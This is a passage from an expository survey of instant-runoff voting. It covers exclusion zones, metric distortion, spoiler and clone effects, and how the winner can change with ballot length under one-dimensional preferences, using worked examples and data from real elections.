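| Evenly spread | Exclusion zone from 0.167 to 0.833 |
| Three times as dense at the ends as in the middle | Exclusion zone from 0.043 to 0.957 |
| Most at the ends, none in the middle | No candidate between 0.423 and 0.577 can win if both outer groups have a candidate |

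All four electorates are 1-Euclidean, so that condition alone does not make IRV favour moderates. The protection is weakest in polarised electorates, where people may want it most.

Tomlinson and colleagues mention another way to read the result for evenly spread voters. Suppose people judge a candidate's distance by the number of voters in between. By this measure, every electorate is evenly spread, and the zone always contains the central two-thirds of voters. But this is a different assumption about how people rank candidates, and it can produce different ballots from the same positions.

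### More than one dimension

Tomlinson and colleagues extended the study of exclusion zones beyond a single line in a follow-up presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They found that when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle, or over a box with more dimensions, IRV has no exclusion zone except the trivial one that contains every position. This holds whether voters measure distance in a straight line or by adding up the differences on each issue.

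A central candidate is easier to eliminate in two dimensions than in one, because rivals can stand on more than two sides. Suppose voters are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, with one candidate at the centre and four rivals, one towards each side, all 0.44 from the centre and so only 0.06 from the edges. The central candidate gets the voters in a smaller square with sides of 0.44, or 19.4% of the total. Each rival gets 20.2%, so the central candidate is eliminated first. On a line of length 1, two rivals at equal distances from a central candidate can cause this only if they are less than 1/3 away.

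The proof links several such elections in a chain:

1. The centre must belong to every exclusion zone, because it at least ties with any other position in a two-candidate race.
2. If a candidate inside a zone can lose to someone else in any election, the position of that winner must also belong to the zone.
3. Tomlinson and colleagues construct a series of elections in which the winner of each loses the next, starting with the defeat of a candidate at the centre and ending with a winner in a corner.
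4. A corner at best ties with any other position in a two-candidate race, so once the zone includes a corner, it must include everything.

This result does not extend to every two-dimensional electorate. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of a long, thin strip with a large triangle at one end, containing about 61% of the voters, and a small triangle at the other. Suppose voters measure distance by adding up the differences on the two issues. IRV then cannot elect a candidate from the far end of the small side when anyone else is running closer to the majority, because the last of those closer candidates left in the count would receive every vote in the large triangle. Whether a similar example exists for straight-line distance in a connected space is an open question.

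Tomlinson and colleagues also studied voting on networks, in which each person prefers candidates who are fewer friendship links away. In 33 of 56 school friendship networks, they found sets of students that are probably at least approximate exclusion zones. These sets contain 95% of the students on average, so they usually exclude only people on the fringe. They proved that the other 23 networks have no exclusion zone except the whole school.

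### Metric distortion

Exclusion zones describe which positions can win for a known distribution of voters. Metric distortion measures how bad the winner can be when nobody knows the distribution. It is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance from the voters to the best candidate's, over all positions that fit the ballots. A method with a distortion of 3 never elects a candidate more than three times as far from the voters, on average, as the best one.

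Skowron and Elkind, in *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences*, repeat an example of why some distortion is unavoidable. Candidate a is at −1 and candidate b is at 1. Just over half the voters are very slightly to the left of 0, and the rest are at 1. Any sensible method elects a, whom the majority prefers. But the majority is almost indifferent and the minority is exactly at b's position, so a's total distance from the voters is almost three times b's. According to *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025), no method that uses only rankings and no randomness can guarantee a distortion below 3, and some methods achieve 3.

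Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021) prove in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* that the distortion of IRV on a line is at most 15, however many candidates there are. They say they did not try to find the lowest possible bound. The two-candidate example is also on a line, so the worst-case distortion is between 3 and 15.

If D is the distance between the best candidate and the IRV winner, their proof shows that at most half the voters are within D/7 of the best candidate. At least half are farther away than that, so the average distance to the best candidate is at least D/14. The winner is at most D further from any voter than the best candidate is, and D is at most 14 times the best candidate's average distance. The winner's average distance is therefore at most 15 times the best candidate's.

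A majority cannot be that close to the best candidate. Suppose it were. Once IRV has removed every candidate in the immediate area, the majority's votes can go only to the nearest remaining candidate on the left or on the right. In the main case, both of these candidates are still fairly close, and one of them has at least a quarter of all the votes. For the distant candidate to win, IRV must eventually remove the one with that quarter too. At that point, the winner and at least one other distant candidate must each have at least a quarter of the votes, all from outside the nearby majority. This is impossible because fewer than half the voters are outside it.

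Unlike an exclusion zone, this guarantee holds for every 1-Euclidean profile, however polarised or lopsided the electorate. Plurality's distortion has no fixed limit even on a line, where it is 2m − 1 with m candidates, or 5 for three candidates and 19 for ten. The proved limit for IRV is lower than plurality's only when there are at least nine candidates. The Borda count's distortion can also reach 2m − 1 on a line. Under Copeland's method, which elects the candidate with the best record in head-to-head contests, distortion never exceeds 5 in any space.

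IRV's distortion has no fixed limit when voters and candidates can have any distances between them. Skowron and Elkind prove that it grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates, and at least in proportion to the square root of that logarithm. Their example for the lower bound places voters and candidates on a branching tree, with most of the voters near the tips. One extra candidate is a single step from every tip but is no voter's first choice, so IRV eliminates it immediately. IRV then eliminates the candidates at the tips and continues layer by layer towards the root. Votes transfer to candidates further from the voters each time until the candidate at the root wins, and the distortion increases with the height of the tree.

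A line cannot hold so many branches, because a group of voters in one place can divide only between left and right. Anagnostides and colleagues find that a space with few dimensions also limits the distortion. For a fixed number of dimensions, it grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of candidates, and they conjecture that it does not grow with that number at all.

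## Can a losing candidate change who wins?

Under IRV, a losing candidate can change who wins even when preferences satisfy all three conditions. In the 100-voter election, whose profile is 1-Euclidean with or without R, IRV elects L. If R had not run, R's 34 supporters would have ranked C first, and C would have beaten L by 62 to 38. R is therefore a spoiler, and R's supporters, who rank L last, got their worst result because R ran.

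### Why opinion along a line does not prevent spoilers

Even when preferences are single-peaked, a candidate's number of first places depends on who else is running. A new candidate takes first places only from the nearest candidate on each side on the axis. R takes 34 from C and none from L, which is enough to put C last.

Under these conditions, a three-candidate race without ties has a spoiler exactly when there is a center squeeze. If IRV elects the Condorcet winner, that candidate still wins after either loser withdraws, but if IRV elects someone else, the Condorcet winner would have won had the other loser withdrawn. So when voters and candidates are spread evenly along a line, 19.4% of three-candidate races have a spoiler.

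When voters can rank three candidates in any order, a majority cycle also produces a spoiler, because one of the losers beats the winner head-to-head and would win if the other loser withdrew. Merrill's figures for 25 voters with random rankings therefore imply a spoiler in about 12% of three-candidate elections, a smaller share than when voters and candidates are placed on a line.

A spoiler can also be the candidate with the most first places. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, give a hypothetical example based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

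| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 35% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 25% | Kasich | Rubio | Trump |

Nobody ranks Kasich last, so the ballots are single-peaked with Kasich in the middle. IRV eliminates Kasich, and Rubio beats Trump by 60% to 40%. Without Trump, Kasich would have beaten Rubio by 65% to 35%.

### Protection against near-identical candidates

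IRV does prevent one kind of spoiler effect that is common under plurality. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923.

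In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman defined a set of clones as a group of candidates whom every voter ranks in consecutive places. A voting method is independent of clones if removing one of them changes neither whether the group wins nor which candidate outside it can win. Tideman had himself won a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), IRV was the only well-known method Tideman examined that met the criterion.

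To see how this works on a line, suppose a candidate K joins the 100-voter election just to the left of L:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | K | L | C | R |
| 20 | L | K | C | R |
| 14 | C | L | K | R |
| 14 | C | R | L | K |
| 34 | R | C | L | K |

Under plurality, K is a spoiler. Without K, L would have won with 38 votes, but with K running, L gets only 20 and R wins with 34. Under IRV, K is eliminated first and all 18 of K's ballots pass to L. The count then continues as it did without K, and L beats R by 52 to 48.

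*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) adapts Tideman's general proof, which has three main steps:

1. When IRV eliminates a clone while another remains, all of the eliminated clone's ballots pass to another clone. The group's total and everyone else's totals stay the same.
2. When IRV eliminates a candidate outside the group, a ballot passes to the group exactly when it would have passed to a single candidate in the group's place. That outsider had fewer votes than any one clone, and so fewer than the whole group, and would also have gone out if only one clone had run.
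3. Once only one clone is left, the totals are therefore the same as if the others had never run.

Berker and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not determine which clone wins. If 20 voters had ranked K first and 18 had ranked L first, IRV would have eliminated L and elected K, although 80 of the 100 voters prefer L to K. R also makes C lose, and the guarantee does not prevent this because R is not a clone of any other candidate.

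### When candidates are almost clones

Exact clones are unlikely in a large election. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) found none in 1,070 sets of ballots from Scottish local elections, even though parties often ran several candidates. In the average election, 24% of voters ranked someone between the two candidates closest to being clones.

On a line, moving two candidates closer together usually makes them more like clones. If K and L are a distance d apart, only voters in an interval of length d/2 rank a third candidate between them. With K at −0.1, L at 0 and C at 1, for example, these are the voters between 0.45 and 0.5. In Delemazure's computer-generated elections, one-dimensional profiles generally contained pairs that were close to being clones, while two- and three-dimensional profiles did not have such close pairs.

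But even a few voters in that interval can matter. Suppose three of them rank L C K R, and the other ballots are divided slightly differently:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | K L C R |
| 15 | L K C R |
| 3 | L C K R |
| 15 | C L K R |
| 15 | C R L K |
| 32 | R C L K |

Without K, L has 38 first places, R has 32 and C has 30. IRV eliminates C, and L beats R by 53 to 47. With K in the race, L has 18 first places, and IRV eliminates L first. Fifteen of these ballots pass to K and three to C, which puts C ahead of R by 33 to 32. IRV then eliminates R, and C beats K by 65 to 35. Adding K changes the winner from L to C, although 97 of the 100 voters rank K and L next to each other.

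In this case, the spoiler helps the Condorcet winner, so with four or more candidates, a spoiler is possible even when IRV elects the Condorcet winner.

A weaker kind of protection requires only that at least one of two near-clones can withdraw without changing whether one of the pair wins or, if neither does, which other candidate wins. Delemazure proves that IRV cannot guarantee even this with at least four candidates and unrestricted ballots, however close the two are to being clones. With three candidates and no ties, IRV does guarantee it if at most a third of voters rank the third candidate between the two.

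This is not enough to prevent spoilers. In the original 100-voter election, only 14 voters rank L between C and R, so C and R qualify. C can withdraw without affecting the result, as the weaker version requires, but R's withdrawal still makes C win.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

A stronger requirement rules out all spoilers, whether or not they resemble another candidate. Economists call it independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they use that name for several different conditions. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008) uses John Nash's version, which says that a winning candidate must still win if any of the other candidates drop out. Kenneth Arrow's version concerns whether a method's ranking of two candidates changes when voters change their opinions of the others.

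Dasgupta and Maskin give two reasons for the requirement. It prevents candidates with no chance of winning from affecting the result, and it is closely connected with removing voters' incentive to vote strategically. They also prove that no method can satisfy it for all possible rankings together with four other requirements:

- The method treats all voters equally.
- It treats all candidates equally.
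- It never elects a candidate if every voter prefers the same rival.
- It produces a single winner, apart from rare ties.

They therefore look for restrictions on voters' rankings under which a method can meet all five. Any of the three one-dimensional conditions is enough for a method that elects Condorcet winners, since a candidate who beats every rival still beats the remaining ones after some withdraw. None of the three is enough for IRV, as R's effect on the 100-voter election shows.

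### The ballots that rule out spoilers

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that plurality satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and so is free of spoilers, if and only if voters' possible rankings meet a condition they call "limited favoritism". The condition is that, of any three candidates, there is one whom no voter ranks above both of the others. They add that the same is true of runoff voting.

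*Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (Markström, Riis and Zhou, 2024) connects this condition to single-peakedness. A domain is a set of rankings that voters may hold. In an "Arrow's single-peaked" domain, every three candidates include one whom no voter ranks last of the three. This is more general than ordinary single-peakedness because the candidates need not all fit on one axis. For example, the ballots d a b c and d c b a meet Arrow's condition but fit no single axis.

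Reversing every ranking in such a domain turns "never last" into "never first", which is limited favoritism. Plurality and runoff voting therefore satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives on exactly the reversed domains, which Markström and colleagues call "Arrow's single-dipped".

The simplest single-dipped preferences do have an axis. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, give the example of choosing a site for a landfill or a prison. Each person has a least preferred place, the dip, and likes sites better the further they are from it on either side. Grofman and Feld's "single-troughed" preferences have the same shape. On the axis a b c d, the possible rankings are:

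| Favourite | Single-dipped rankings |
|---|---|
| a | a b c d, a b d c, a d b c, a d c b |
| d | d c b a, d c a b, d a c b, d a b c |

These are the eight single-peaked rankings in reverse. Only a and d can come first, because any site between the ends is worse than the end site on the same side of the dip. Unless a and d tie, one of them has a majority of first places and wins on the first count. Removing losing sites cannot take first places away from the winner, so no losing site can be a spoiler.

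The argument also works without an axis. If three candidates each had first-place votes, each would be ranked above the other two on some ballot, which limited favoritism rules out. So at most two candidates have first-place votes, and unless they tie, one of them has a majority.

### Does the theorem apply to IRV?

The theorem applies to a two-round runoff, not full IRV. Dasgupta and Maskin define runoff voting as a system in which the two candidates with the most first-place votes go to a second round if nobody has a majority. With four or more candidates, this can elect a different candidate than IRV would.

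The result nevertheless holds for IRV as well. If the possible rankings meet limited favoritism, IRV elects the candidate with a majority of first places, so there is no spoiler. If they do not, there are three candidates who are each above the other two on some possible ballot. In an election among these three, take one such ballot for each candidate. There are two possibilities:

- **One candidate is second on both of the other ballots.** Give this candidate's ballot 28 voters and the others 38 and 34. The result is a center squeeze with a spoiler, as in the 100-voter election.
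- **The second choices run in a circle.** Divide the voters almost equally among the three ballots. The majorities then form a cycle, so whoever wins, there is a spoiler.

So if three or more candidates could each be somebody's favourite, IRV cannot be guaranteed free of spoilers. Whether a particular election has one depends on how many voters hold each ranking.

### What the restriction costs

Single-dipped ballots prevent spoilers by leaving only two candidates with any first-place support. Under this restriction, C's 28 supporters in the 100-voter election could not have ranked C first. Suppose half of them voted L C R instead and half voted R C L. L would then win immediately by 52 to 48, and would also beat C by 52 to 48 if R withdrew. R would no longer be a spoiler, but only because C would no longer be the Condorcet winner.

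Single-dippedness allows as many rankings on a given axis as single-peakedness does, 512 with ten candidates. But only two of the ten candidates can be somebody's favourite under single-dippedness, while all ten can under single-peakedness. Dropping the requirement of a common axis still leaves only two possible winners. For nine candidates, Markström and colleagues found 1,066,496 Arrow's single-peaked domains that cannot be enlarged, counting domains that differ only in the candidates' names as one. The reverse of each has just two possible winners.

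On any of these single-dipped domains, IRV, plurality and methods that elect Condorcet winners all choose the candidate with a majority of first-place votes, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer IRV to the others. Single-peaked ballots can also satisfy limited favoritism, but only if at most two candidates receive any first-place votes.

Markström and colleagues say that such results may reveal a weakness in the voting methods or that the requirement may be too strict. It is strict, since a method fails it if even one possible division of the votes violates it. In 93% of the Scottish elections that Delemazure studied, no single loser's withdrawal would have changed the IRV winner. The figure was 68% for plurality and 98% for Ranked Pairs, a method that always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one.

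The 7% failure rate for IRV is higher than the 1.6% that Graham-Squire and McCune found in American elections, but the data differ. The Scottish elections filled several seats and had up to 14 candidates. Delemazure treated them as contests for one seat and used only complete ballots.

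## Can the winner depend on how many candidates voters may rank?

The winner of an IRV election can depend on ballot length, the number of candidates voters may rank, even when every voter ranks the candidates by distance along a line. With five or more candidates, single-peaked, single-crossing and one-dimensional Euclidean preferences each rule out the most extreme dependence. But different ballot lengths can still produce several different winners from the same preferences. In real elections, the winner often changes when voters may rank only one candidate, but rarely when they may rank up to three.

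Officials differ on how many candidates they let voters rank. Minneapolis and Oakland let voters rank three candidates, Alaska four and New York City five, while Maine lets them rank everyone. A bill that failed in the US Congress in 2019 would have set the limit at six for congressional elections. After Utah's first IRV election, the Salt Lake County clerk recommended a limit of three or five because she thought longer ballots confused voters. *Partially Informed Elections* (Stein, 2023) quotes an earlier suggestion that officials may choose these limits mainly for convenience.

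### Almost any sequence of winners

Tomlinson and colleagues assume that each voter has a fixed ranking, complete or not, and copies as much of it from the top as the ballot allows. The first candidate removed depends only on voters' first choices, so it is the same at every ballot length. The second depends on at most the top two names on each ballot, so it is the same whenever voters may rank two or more candidates. In general, the first t removals are the same at every ballot length of t or more.

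If IRV removes a candidate t-th when voters can rank everyone, that candidate cannot win when voters may rank t or more candidates. The first candidate removed therefore cannot win at any ballot length, so at most k − 1 of the k candidates can win as the length varies.

For unrestricted rankings, Tomlinson and colleagues prove that there is no other constraint. For each length, one can pick any candidate whom this rule does not exclude, and some set of ballots will produce exactly that sequence of winners. One candidate could win at every odd length and another at every even length, for example. Or k − 1 different candidates could win, as in this election with 24 voters:

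| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | D | C |
| 4 | A | | |
| 6 | B | | |
| 6 | C | | |
| 3 | D | B | |
| 2 | D | C | |

The winner is different at each of the first three lengths:

- **Length 1:** A wins with 7 first places.
- **Length 2:** D goes out first, with 5 votes. Three of these ballots pass to B and two to C, so B has 9, C has 8 and A has 7. A goes out next. Three of A's supporters would have listed C third, but the ballot has no room, so all seven ballots are exhausted. C then goes out and B wins.
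- **Length 3:** The count is the same until A goes out. Three of A's ballots now pass to C, who beats B by 11 to 9.

A's ballots rank D second and C third. D is eliminated before A, so these ballots transfer to C only if voters may rank at least three candidates. Tomlinson and colleagues use the same method for any number of candidates. Each elimination puts the next winner one vote ahead of everyone else and the next candidate to be eliminated in last place. If voters may rank t candidates, no votes transfer after the first t − 1 eliminations, so whoever is leading at that point wins.

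No smaller electorate can let three of four candidates win at different ballot lengths, unless ties decide the result. D is eliminated first at every length, so A, B and C must each win at one length. The same candidate is eliminated second at lengths two and three, so that candidate must be A, the plurality winner, who wins at length one. A must therefore fall from first place to last among the remaining three when D's votes transfer.

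B and C each start at least one vote behind A, so each needs two of D's ballots to overtake A. D needs a fifth ballot to put one of them alone in the lead. B and C must each have more first places than D, and A must have more than either, so the minimum is 5 + 6 + 6 + 7 = 24 voters. For k > 3 candidates, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 2k² − 2k voters, which the construction always achieves. Ten candidates need 180 voters, or 765 if no two candidates may ever have the same number of votes.

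These constructions rely on incomplete ballots. Tomlinson and colleagues also used linear programming to search for examples with complete ballots. For every number of candidates k from four to ten, they found a set of ballots that produces k − 1 different winners as the number of candidates voters may rank varies. The example with five candidates has 55 voters and the one with ten has 4,855. The researchers suspect that such examples exist for any number of candidates but have no general construction.

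### Why the three conditions rule out the maximum

For k − 1 different candidates to win as the number of candidates voters may rank changes, the plurality winner must fall from first place to last when the first eliminated candidate, X, has their votes transferred. The other k − 2 candidates must all overtake the plurality winner, so each must receive some of X's votes. With five or more candidates, at least three must receive votes from X.

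If the ballots are single-peaked, this is impossible because X's votes can pass only to X's two neighbours on the axis.

A single-crossing profile also cannot have k − 1 truncation winners, because X's votes can again transfer to at most two candidates. If three candidates received them, one of the three would have no first-place votes, and IRV would have eliminated that candidate before X. A 1-Euclidean profile is both single-peaked and single-crossing, so it cannot have k − 1 truncation winners either.

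The theorem covers five or more candidates, but four single-peaked candidates cannot produce three winners either. Both of the candidates who overtake would have to be neighbours of X, so the plurality winner would be at an end of the axis. A ballot that starts with an end candidate can only list that candidate's neighbour second. When the plurality winner is eliminated, the ballots therefore transfer the same way at lengths two and three, and the same candidate wins at both.

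With three candidates, two winners are possible even on a line, since plurality and IRV can elect different candidates there.

### How many winners remain possible?

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of truncation winners on single-peaked ballots can still grow with the number of candidates, at least in proportion to its square root. Their construction gives three winners with 6 candidates and 18 voters. The axis is 1, f, 2, g, h, 3, and the numbered candidates win at the ballot lengths that match their names:

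| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 2 | f, 2 |
| 3 | g, h, 3 |

Each ballot lists an unbroken stretch of the axis, as single-peakedness requires. At every length, h goes out first, with no first places, followed by f and then g. The ballot length determines which of their votes reach the remaining candidates:

| Ballot length | Votes for 1 | Votes for 2 | Votes for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
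| 1 | **5** | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | **6** | 4 |
| 3 or more | 5 | 6 | **7** |

If voters may rank up to two candidates, f's ballots transfer to candidate 2, but g's ballots name only g and h, who have both been eliminated. If voters may rank up to three, g's ballots also name candidate 3 and transfer to that candidate. The supporters of candidates 1, 2 and 3 list no second choice, so no more votes transfer and whoever leads at this point wins.

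A fourth winner needs a longer delay, so the construction adds a new group made up of that winner and three extra candidates. For κ winners, it uses κ(κ+1)/2 candidates and three times as many voters as candidates. Four winners therefore take 10 candidates, and ten winners take 55. With unrestricted preferences, 55 candidates could produce 54 different winners.

Tomlinson and colleagues do not know the maximum number of different winners that changing the ballot length can produce when ballots are single-peaked. With k candidates, it could be as high as k − 2. They leave open whether the number of winners can also keep growing with k under single-crossing or 1-Euclidean preferences.

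### The same examples on a line

The 18 ballots can come from voters on a line if the candidates are in three tight clusters that are far apart. Candidate 1 is at 0, f is at 20, candidate 2 is at 21, g is at 30, h is at 31 and candidate 3 is at 32. Each voter stands at the position of their first choice. A voter at 20 then ranks f first and candidate 2 second, and a voter at 30 ranks g, h and candidate 3 in that order, so every ballot is the start of a ranking by distance. Larger versions of the construction fit on a line in the same way.

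This assumes that voters who stop early have a complete ranking and have left part of it off the ballot. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, use the same idea when they call a set of incomplete ballots "possibly single-peaked" if the ballots can all be completed to fit one axis. Tomlinson and colleagues instead describe a voter who stops as indifferent among the remaining candidates. On that reading, no positions on a line can produce these ballots, because a voter who lists only candidate 1 would have to be equally far from five others, and at most two candidates can be the same distance from a voter.

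With complete ballots, the question of how to read them does not arise. Three winners are still possible, and with only five candidates. Put 2, f, g, 3 and 1 at 0, 2, 6, 11 and 40, and let each voter stand at the position of their favourite:

| Voters | Position | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 f g 3 1 |
| 2 | 2 | f 2 g 3 1 |
| 3 | 6 | g f 3 2 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 g f 2 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 1 3 g f 2 |

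Candidate 1 wins at length one with 5 first places. At longer lengths, the count goes like this:

1. f goes out first and passes two votes to candidate 2, who now has 6.
2. g goes out next, with 3 votes. The second name on g's ballots is f, who is already out.
3. At length two, g's ballots are therefore exhausted. Candidate 3 has only 4 votes and goes out. Those ballots are exhausted too, because their second name is g. Candidate 2 beats candidate 1 by 6 to 5.
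4. At length three or more, g's ballots pass to candidate 3, who now has 7. Candidate 1 goes out, and those five ballots also pass to candidate 3, who beats candidate 2 by 12 to 6.

As no five-candidate election that meets any of the three conditions can have four truncation winners, three is the maximum for each condition.

The clusters also give a general lower bound for complete ballots. The construction uses κ clusters and adds candidates with no first-place votes to each until it has κ members. The added candidates are placed beyond the numbered candidate so that the transfers stay the same. Voters who rank at most κ candidates then list only candidates from their own cluster. The added names have no more effect than blank spaces, because those candidates are eliminated first. This gives κ winners among κ² candidates, so under all three conditions the number of winners can grow at least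 as fast as the square root of the number of candidates.

### How often the winner changes in simulations

Tomlinson and colleagues ran simulations with up to 40 candidates. In one set, 1,000 voters had random rankings. In the other, voters spread evenly along a line ranked the candidates from nearest to farthest. The researchers compared the winner at each ballot length with the winner when voters rank every candidate.

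With short ballots, IRV was less likely to elect the full-ballot winner on the line than with random rankings. When voters could rank up to three candidates, the chance first fell below 50% at nine candidates on the line and at twelve with random rankings. But when voters on the line could rank more than half of the candidates, IRV almost always elected the full-ballot winner. With random rankings, the chance rose gradually as ballots became longer.

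The jump probably occurs because, when candidates are arranged on a line, the last two remaining usually stand on opposite sides of the middle. A voter at the far left who ranks more than half of the candidates must rank everyone in the left half, including the left-hand finalist. With a shorter ballot, this voter may rank only candidates who are eliminated early.

The average number of truncation winners was almost the same in the two settings. It was about two for up to ten candidates and rose to about four with 40 candidates. In 10,000 simulated elections for each number of candidates, elections with ten winners first appeared at around 40 candidates. The average was slightly lower for elections on the line and for elections in which voters stopped at a random point in their ranking.

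Restricting preferences to a line therefore rules out the theoretical maximum number of different winners across ballot lengths, which was extremely rare anyway, but does little to prevent the common case of two. This comparison covers only evenly spread voters. Tomlinson and colleagues did not simulate polarised electorates or ones concentrated around the centre.

Earlier simulations by Kilgour, Grégoire and Foley (2020) also found that ballot length often affects who wins. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (Dickerson, Martin and McCune, 2024) summarises the results. When voters with random rankings could list only two names, the winner differed from the full-ballot winner in about 20% of four-candidate elections, 30% of five-candidate elections and 40% of six-candidate elections. The rates were similar when voters ranked candidates by distance. With distance-based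 rankings, about 55% of six-candidate elections had two possible winners depending on ballot length, and about 5% had three.

Ballot length also affects other voting methods. Stein simulated four of them with voters whose rankings varied around a common ranking. The Coombs rule was the least likely to elect the same winner on shorter ballots as on full ones, and a two-round runoff was the most likely. Coombs removes the candidate with the most last places, which voters cannot report on a short ballot. Its guarantee of electing the Condorcet winner on single-peaked ballots is therefore less useful where officials limit how many candidates voters may rank.

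### Real elections

Tomlinson and colleagues recounted 168 real elections at every ballot length up to the one the election had used. In 41 of them, two different candidates won at different lengths, and in one election, three did. That election was held by an unnamed organisation and had 104 voters and 26 candidates. The winner changed back and forth as the ballots became longer.

The winner depended on ballot length in about 14% of elections whose original ballots had room for up to five names, and in about 35% of those with room for more. Longer ballots usually mean more candidates, and they also give researchers more lengths to test.

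One of the 168 elections was the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. Kurt Wright had the most first-choice votes, so he would have won if voters could rank only one candidate, but Bob Kiss won the actual count. If voters could rank two, the race would have been so close that a small change in the ballots could have elected either man.

To see what similar electorates might have done, Tomlinson and colleagues drew new sets of ballots at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed. Some of these sets produced as many as six truncation winners, but the average for every election was between one and two.

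Dickerson and colleagues point out two problems with this collection that could hide effects of ballot length. In some elections, one candidate had a majority of first places and so would win at any ballot length. In others, the official limit had already stopped voters from ranking everyone. They therefore used 1,171 elections without either problem, mostly from Scottish local government, with others from the United States and the American Psychological Association. They found two different winners, depending on ballot length, in 293 elections and three in 14. Together these make up 26% of the elections, close to the quarter that Tomlinson and colleagues found.

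Most of these changes occur only at length one, where IRV is the same as plurality. The first row below shows how often, in per cent, a limit gives the same winner as full ballots. The second shows how often IRV elects the Condorcet winner, leaving out elections with no Condorcet winner and those in which the Condorcet winner loses at every length.

| Names allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
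| Same winner as full ballots | 76.1 | 89.7 | 96.8 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Condorcet winner elected | 77.2 | 90.2 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.5 |

Each column includes only elections with enough candidates for the limit to matter. If length one is excluded, no election had more than two different winners across the lengths. Above length five, the winner changed only in an 11-candidate contest in North Ayrshire in 2012, where Joe Cullinane wins at length nine and John Ferguson wins at every other length.

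Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, and Dickerson and colleagues treated them as contests for one. They expect this to make results closer, and so more sensitive to ballot length, than in ordinary single-seat elections. In the 132 elections that really filled one seat, a limit of two or more names changed the winner in only three:

- **New York City Council, District 50, Republican primary, 2021:** David Carr wins with full ballots but would have lost with room for only two names.
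- **Isle of Bute by-election, 2021:** Liz McCabe wins with full ballots, but Kim Findlay would have won with room for three names or fewer.
- **Glasgow by-election, 2021:** Jill Brown wins with room for three names or more, but Abdul Bostani would have won with room for one or two.

Longer ballots usually helped the Condorcet winner. In seven elections, however, the Condorcet winner would have won at some shorter ballot length but lost with full ballots. In 21, the Condorcet winner won at one length, lost at a longer one and won again at a still longer one.

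This can also happen on a line. Suppose we add a seventh candidate at −1, who gets no first places, to the three clusters from before, and all 18 voters rank everyone by distance. Candidate 2 is now the Condorcet winner. With ballots of length one, two and three, the winners are still candidates 1, 2 and 3 respectively. At length four, the five supporters of candidate 1 can also list candidate 2, who then beats candidate 3 by 11 to 7. Candidate 2 also wins at every longer length.

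Dickerson and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of up to 1,001 ballots from each election. Changing the ranking limit produced four different winners in only 62 of more than a million sets with at least five candidates. The effects were much smaller than in the earlier simulations. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that this is because real elections usually have only a few front-runners, while simulated candidates are often evenly matched. Another likely reason is that many real voters rank only a few candidates, so a limit removes little from their ballots.

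Neither study separates one-dimensional elections from the rest. The results therefore show how much ballot length matters in practice, but not whether any of the three conditions reduces its effect.

### When voters stop early

A limit cuts off every longer ballot after the same rank, but voters who choose to stop early do so at different ranks. Their ballots can fail to reveal a Condorcet winner even when the electorate is single-peaked. Suppose 4 voters rank a b c, 3 rank b c a and 2 rank c b a. With complete ballots, b beats a by 5 to 4 and c by 7 to 2. IRV eliminates c and elects b.

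Now suppose the first group lists only a, the second lists b and c, and the third lists only c. If unlisted candidates count as tied for last, a beats b by 4 to 3, b beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. IRV again removes c, but the ballots listing only c are now exhausted, so a beats b by 4 to 3. Fitzsimmons and Lackner warn that possibly single-peaked ballots no longer guarantee consistent majorities, and the majorities here form a cycle.

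Many ballots can drop out before the final round, either because the rules limit how many candidates voters may rank or because voters choose to rank fewer. In New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 404,513 votes to 397,316. About 140,000 ballots, 15% of the total and almost 20 times the margin, no longer counted for either candidate. Some of these voters may have ranked all five candidates allowed, while others ranked fewer.

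*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) uses several models of voters' preferences to fill in the missing choices on exhausted ballots and examines whether this would change the result. It covers 110 elections: 54 New York City primaries, 52 elections in Alaska and four multi-seat contests in Portland, Oregon. In 107 of them, completing the ballots was very unlikely to change the outcome. This agrees with the small effects that Dickerson and colleagues found for limits of three or more, although nobody can check whether the filled-in choices match what voters would have ranked.

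Such guesses are difficult because researchers know little about why voters stop ranking candidates. McCune and colleagues simulated voters who leave out distant candidates and voters who stop at random, but they say they do not know which model is more realistic and know of no thorough study of voters' reasons.

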